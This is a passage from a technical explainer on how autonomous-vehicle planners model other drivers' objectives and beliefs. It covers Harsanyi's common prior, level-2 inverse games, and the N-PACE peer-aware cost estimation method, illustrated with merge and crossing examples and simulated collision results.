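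The mix of drivers in that population then determines what the policy assumes about other drivers. Suppose one simulated driver in ten is aggressive in the merge example. M's expected cost is 1.9 if it goes and 4 if it waits, so a policy trained there should learn to go. If half the drivers in some city are aggressive, the expected cost of going rises to 5.5 and M should wait. An engineer with an explicit Bayesian planner can change p from 0.1 to 0.5. An engineer with a self-play policy would have to retrain it with a different population, unless the policy could infer the drivers' types from their current positions and speeds. Engineers can make the policy more cautious by changing the reward weights it takes as input, but this does not change what it has learned to expect from other drivers.

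Engineers can examine a trained policy from outside. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one vehicle at a time from a scene and measured how much the policy's choice of action changed. The size of the change indicates which vehicles the policy responds to, but not what it predicts they will do.

PlusAI (2026), which makes software for driverless trucks, describes combining a learned policy with explicit checks. The company calls driving a "rolling negotiation with other drivers" and uses self-play to practice it. In its driving system, SuperDrive, a planner proposes several trajectories, and a safety layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. This is the company's description of its own product, not a test result. A collision check can reject a bad trajectory without knowing why the policy proposed it, but it still needs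 a forecast of where the other vehicles will go, which in a merge depends on what their drivers want.

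## When every vehicle is uncertain about the others

Most planners that estimate another driver's objective assume that the driver already knows the ego vehicle's. LUCIDGames states this assumption explicitly, and *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) points out that multi-hypothesis games and contingency games also treat the other players as fully informed. If two cars both run such a planner, each wrongly assumes that the other knows its objective.

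### Beliefs about beliefs

Planners assume that each vehicle knows the others' objectives because dropping this assumption leads to the regress that Harsanyi described. Each vehicle then needs expectations about the others' payoffs (first-order), expectations about the others' first-order expectations (second-order), and so on. With n vehicles, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, so a vehicle among three others needs 3 first-order and 9 second-order expectations.

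Higher-level beliefs can change what a car should do. In the merge example, suppose the driver of an ordinary T thinks M will go with probability q. T's expected cost is then 3 − q for yielding and 10q for holding, so T should yield only if q is above 3/11, or about 27%. Now suppose M's planner assigns a 90% probability to T being ordinary. M should go if an ordinary T would yield. But T's driver may have been speeding a moment ago and may expect M to treat them as aggressive and wait, in which case they will hold. If M's planner predicts this, M should wait, even though T is probably ordinary. A false belief at any higher level can have the same effect.

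Some planners limit the levels of nested beliefs they model. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (2019) assumes that all agents have models of one another's costs and considers only first-order beliefs, to avoid "an explosion in parameters in the recursive beliefs over beliefs". In its racing example, approximate models of the other cars were enough to improve performance.

### One table for every level

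Harsanyi's lottery closes the regress without cutting it short. In his example of two competing firms, chance determines each firm's costs and also how much each firm finds out about the other. A version for the merge needs only four probabilities:

| | M's sensors suggest "ordinary" | M's sensors suggest "aggressive" |
|---|---|---|
| **T is ordinary** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **T is aggressive** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

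T's driver knows the row, M's planner knows the column, and both know the whole table. If the sensors suggest "ordinary", the probability that T is aggressive is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, and M goes. If they suggest "aggressive", it is 1/2, and M waits. An ordinary T cannot see M's sensor reading, but its driver can work out that M will go with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and so yields. M's planner can work out the same 71%, T's driver can work out that M's planner has done so, and the table answers every further question of this kind. (Waiting and holding remains an equilibrium as well.)

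The shared table is a common prior. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, a game has one if a single distribution π gives every type's belief,

pᵢ(· | tᵢ) = π(· | tᵢ),

where tᵢ is player i's type. The definition of a Bayesian game does not require this, and the players may start from different distributions.

Suppose T's driver uses a different table, with 0.1 and 0.6 in the top row, because the driver thinks autonomous cars usually mistake ordinary people for aggressive ones. An ordinary T then expects M to go with probability 1/7, which is below the threshold, so T holds. M's sensors suggest "ordinary", so M goes, and each car incurs a cost of 10. T's driver and M both had the costs right and reasoned correctly, but they used different tables.

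### Why drivers might not share a table

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. The question is more pressing on the road, because to share the probabilities in the table above, a human driver would have to know how often an autonomous car's sensors misjudge people, and hardly any driver does.

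A shared prior can also be wrong. In the simulated encounters of *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (2020), two drivers might each start out 80% sure that the other is non-aggressive when both are aggressive. The paper compares ordinary estimation with "empathetic" estimation, in which a driver accounts for the fact that the other may not know its type. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the paper found empathy necessary when the drivers' true traits did not match the shared belief.

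The common prior has a theoretical defence. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that if players in a finite model have different priors but agree about which cases are possible, then for any chosen number of levels, some other model with a common prior reproduces their beliefs up to that level. The two tables above have no zeros, so M and T meet this condition, and their disagreement does not rule out a common prior in some more elaborate model. But the theorem doesn't identify which model the driver of T has in mind, which is what M's planner needs to know.

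### Each car solves its own game

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *What Do Agents Think Others Would Do?*, do without a common prior. Each car in their model has its own true cost function and a single guess at every other car's. It solves the game as if its guesses were correct, then carries out its own part of the resulting equilibrium. The motion an observer sees is therefore a patchwork, with car 1's part taken from one equilibrium and car 2's from another. They call this a level-2 game. (The name has nothing to do with level-2 players in level-k reasoning, since every car here computes a full equilibrium.)

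The crossing with mismatched weights was a small level-2 game. Car 1's planner assumed that car 2's weight on delay was 1, car 2's planner used the true value of 3, and the cars arrived at 4 and 5.5 seconds. A level-1 observer, who assumes that both cars know the true costs, has to explain both arrivals with one value for that weight. The closest fit is about 1.7, which predicts arrivals at 3.75 and 5.75 seconds. A level-2 observer can fit each car separately and find that car 1 planned with a weight of 1 and car 2 with a weight of 3.

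The observer cannot tell from this which car was mistaken, because with equal multipliers each car's planned arrival depends only on the ratio between the two weights it uses. Car 2 may give delay three times as much weight as car 1 does, or it may give delay the same weight and wrongly estimate car 1's weight at a third of its own.

### Side by side in two lanes

Khan and colleagues tested how false guesses about the other car's goal affect a lane change. Two simulated cars started almost level, car 1 in the top lane and car 2 in the bottom one. Both wanted to drive in the middle of the top lane at 2 metres per second, and they had to stay at least 2 metres apart. One therefore had to get ahead before car 2 could move over. Across 64 simulations, the researchers varied each car's guess about where on the 4-metre-wide road the other wanted to be. The cars replanned every 0.3 seconds for 15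 seconds but never revised their guesses.

When both guesses were right, car 2 changed lanes. It also changed lanes early in many runs with wrong guesses, though sometimes with an aggressive swerve that might be unsafe on a road. In some runs the cars drove side by side for a while before car 2 moved over, and in others they stayed deadlocked and car 2 never changed lanes. A deadlock could happen because car 1's planner has no reason to make room if it assumes that car 2 wants to stay in the bottom lane. Car 2's planner may also wait for a gap that never opens if it assumes that car 1 is about to leave the top lane.

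A level-1 observer who watches the deadlock will probably conclude that both cars want to stay in their lanes. The observer assumes that each car knows what the other wants, so if both wanted the top lane, one would speed up or drop back to let car 2 in. Neither does, and the observer's conclusion fits the motion well until car 2 changes lanes.

The deadlocks show that wrong guesses about goals are enough to stop two otherwise capable planners. A deadlock between people would probably end sooner, because they would start to doubt their guesses after several seconds alongside each other.

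### Recovering the guesses

Khan and colleagues infer both the cars' objectives and their guesses about each other's objectives from recorded motion. They start with trial values, solve each car's game, and compare that car's part of the equilibrium with its recorded motion. They then use implicit differentiation to find which way to adjust the values. The games are separate, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

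They ran this on one of the encounters that began in deadlock, using positions with a standard error of 0.1 metres and a moving window of 1.5 seconds. During the deadlock, level-2 inference did no better than level-1 inference. Both methods estimated that the cars were aiming for the centre of the road, which was also the initial guess. Once car 2 began to change lanes, both methods correctly inferred that the two cars were aiming for the top lane, and level-2 inference also recovered car 2's false guess about car 1.

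The level-2 estimate of car 1's guess about car 2 moved in the right direction, towards the bottom of the road, but stopped short of the true value. By then the cars were far enough apart that car 1's best action hardly depended on car 2's objective, so car 1's motion provided almost no further evidence about its guess. In this run, level-2 inference explained the deadlock only after it had ended, which makes it more useful for studying traffic than for helping a car out of a deadlock.

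Khan and colleagues prove that the fitting problem is non-convex even when the game is linear-quadratic and the observer sees every action. As with the maximum-likelihood method, the search may therefore stop at a local optimum. It may also slow down where the error is nearly flat. In the crossing game, for example, the squared error in car 2's arrival hardly changes with w once w is large, so a search that starts with w much too high may progress slowly.

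They also give upper and lower bounds on the error of the best level-1 fit in linear-quadratic games. The upper bound grows with the difference between the game each car thinks it is playing and the true one, and is zero when every guess is right. The lower bound is meant to show that a level-1 observer must do worse as the cars' games diverge. But as printed, it appears to always equal zero, because it includes only the equations for the cars' controls, which do not contain the unknown weights.

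The numerical evidence for level-2 inference is also less decisive than it looks. In a two-player, three-step game, level-2 inference fitted the data better than level-1 inference when the players' guesses differed widely. But it had 12 adjustable weights instead of 6, and its best fit can never be worse because every level-1 explanation is also a level-2 explanation. The lane change is better evidence for level-2 inference, because there level-1 inference gets the cars' objectives wrong.

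### Learning from a car that is also learning

The cars in Khan and colleagues' model never update their guesses about each other's objectives. Soltanian and Zhang show how two cars that both update their guesses can mislead each other. The usual assumption is that the other driver already knows the ego vehicle's cost function. Soltanian and Zhang call such a driver an "expert".

The crossing game shows what goes wrong. Suppose car 1's weight on delay is 3 and car 2's is 1, and each planner starts by guessing that the other's weight is 1. Each can see when the other car is currently heading to arrive, and both revise their guesses at the same moments. Car 2 treats the weights as equal and heads for 6 seconds. If car 1's planner assumes that car 2 knows about the 3, it concludes that car 2's weight must be 3 as well. Continuing in this way gives:

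| Round | Car 1's guess (truth: 1) | Car 2's guess (truth: 3) | Planned arrivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 and 6 | 1.5 s |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 and 6.5 | 2.5 s |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 and 6 | 1.5 s |

The guesses cycle, and the gap is too small in every other round. If the planners changed their guesses only slightly each time, both guesses would settle at about 1.7. The cars would then keep the right gap, even though both guesses would be wrong.

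To fix this, each planner must account for the other car's initial guess. Car 2 began with a guess of 1, so car 1's planner infers from car 2's arrival at 6 that car 2's own weight is 1. Car 2's planner uses the same reasoning on car 1's arrival at 4.5 and infers a weight of 3. Both guesses are correct after one round, and the cars head for 4.5 and 6.5.

Soltanian and Zhang's algorithm, N-PACE (nonlinear peer-aware cost estimation), applies this idea to trajectory games. At each time step, a car does the following:

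1. Solve the game with its own true cost function and its current estimate of the other car's, and carry out the first action.
2. Solve a second game in which its own cost function is replaced by **the other car's current estimate of it**, and predict the other car's action.
3. Compare this prediction with what the other car did, and correct the estimate of its cost function.
4. Apply the other car's learning rule to its own action, to work out what the other car now believes about it.

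Both games use the iLQGames solver. A planner that treats the other driver as an expert uses its own true cost function in step 2 and skips step 4.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that the difference matters when each car's action depends linearly on its own unknown parameter, as it may when that parameter is a destination. In the simplest case, with one number to learn and no noise, an error e in the estimate of one car's parameter changes under N-PACE to

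(1 − αm²) · e,

where α is the learning rate and m measures how strongly the car's parameter affects its action. The error shrinks at every step if α is small and m is not zero. Under the expert assumption it changes to

(1 − αm²) · e − αmc · e′,

where e′ is the error in the estimate of the other car's parameter and c measures how strongly a car's action depends on what it believes about the other. Each error now feeds the other, and if c is large enough the estimates may fail to converge at any learning rate. The proof does not cover the driving tests, in which the unknown number multiplies a curved penalty for closeness.

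### Thirteen collisions or four

In the first test, a simulated human steered a lunar lander and knew only the horizontal position of the landing site, while an autopilot controlled the thrust and knew only the vertical position. The lander came down closer to the site with N-PACE than under the expert assumption or with a planner that fitted a simple rule to the partner's past actions instead of solving a game.

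In the main driving test, two cars met at a crossing, and neither knew how much weight the other placed on keeping its distance. Soltanian and Zhang drew 300 pairs of weights between 20 and 50 and gave both cars the same method for each pair. One baseline, "worst case", doesn't estimate the other car's weight and plans for the most unfavourable weight that car could have.

| Method used by both cars | Collisions in 300 runs | Average time to cross | Average control effort |
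|---|---|---|---|
| True costs known | 0 | 1.50 s | 5.00 m/s² |
| Other car treated as an expert | 13 | 1.59 s | 4.92 m/s² |
| Worst case | 2 | 1.65 s | 6.23 m/s² |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 s | 4.86 m/s² |
| N-PACE with signalling | 0 | 1.50 s | 5.44 m/s² |

The cars had no collisions when they knew each other's objectives, so the 13 collisions resulted from not knowing them and from how the cars tried to learn them. N-PACE reduced collisions from 13 to four without noticeably slowing the cars. Soltanian and Zhang attribute the remaining four to the time learning takes. The worst-case planner had even fewer collisions but needed much more acceleration and braking.

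Signalling addresses the delay. It adds to each car's cost the term

η · (the other car's estimate of my weight − my true weight)²,

so a car gains by moving in a way that makes its own priorities easier to read. This is the reverse of probing. Looking ahead over the whole plan would be too slow, so each car considers only how its next action will change the other's estimate. Soltanian and Zhang prove that a larger η never leaves that estimate further from the truth after the next step, other things being equal. The table shows the result for η = 1. There was one collision with η = 0.1 and none with η = 10. Signalling brought the crossing time back to what the cars achieved with known costs, at the price of about 12% more control effort than N-PACE alone. The difference between four collisions and none is small for 300 runs, so the faster crossings are the clearer benefit.

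### What the two cars still have to share

N-PACE replaces shared knowledge of costs with shared knowledge of how each car learns. A car can track the other's estimate of its costs only if it knows the other's learning rule and starting estimate. When both cars begin with the same estimates and track each other correctly, their estimates remain identical, and Soltanian and Zhang describe the learning as "effectively centralized". These common starting estimates play much the same role as Harsanyi's common prior. The method also requires each car to observe the other's controls, such as acceleration and steering.

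Soltanian and Zhang tested how much error N-PACE tolerates in a merge between a very aggressive car, with a weight of 5, and a car with a weight of 80. Each car began by guessing that the other's weight was 100. In 50 runs, each car was wrong by up to 70% about the other's first guess. In another 50, each was wrong by up to 55% about the initial variance of the other's belief, which affects how fast the other car learns. N-PACE converged to the true weights in every run, but it began to diverge with larger errors about the first guess. In an earlier version of the paper, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) report that a merge with these weights ended in a collision when each car treated the other as an expert, though they add that the expert assumption does not always lead to one.

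That tolerance is generous for two cars that both learn in roughly the expected way. A human driver may learn by a very different rule or, if distracted, not learn at all. If T's driver has not noticed M, the driver's estimate of M's costs never changes, but M's planner would keep updating its record of that estimate after each of M's actions. Signalling to such a driver would have no effect. Soltanian and Zhang leave unknown learning rules to future work and note that the method becomes computationally demanding with many vehicles.

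Neither method yet plans a car's actions using what the other driver believes. Khan and colleagues infer beliefs as an outside observer, such as a city regulator studying traffic, and leave planning with those beliefs to future work. N-PACE does control the car, but without signalling it uses the other car's beliefs only to interpret that car's past actions. In step 1 it still solves the game with the ego vehicle's true cost function, as if the other car knew it. The ego vehicle may therefore expect a response to priorities that the other car has not yet discovered.

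Both methods also stop the regress after a few levels. In Khan and colleagues' method, each car estimates the other's costs but plans as if the other shared its estimates. N-PACE goes one level further, to the other car's estimate of the ego vehicle, and takes the starting point of that estimate as given. Stopping somewhere seems reasonable, since people presumably do too, and *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) extends Harsanyi's types to players who reason only to a limited depth. But the planner then has to correctly predict where the other driver stops. In the merge example, M could know T's costs exactly, as well as what T's driver believes about M's costs, and still pull out in front of a driver who expected it to wait.
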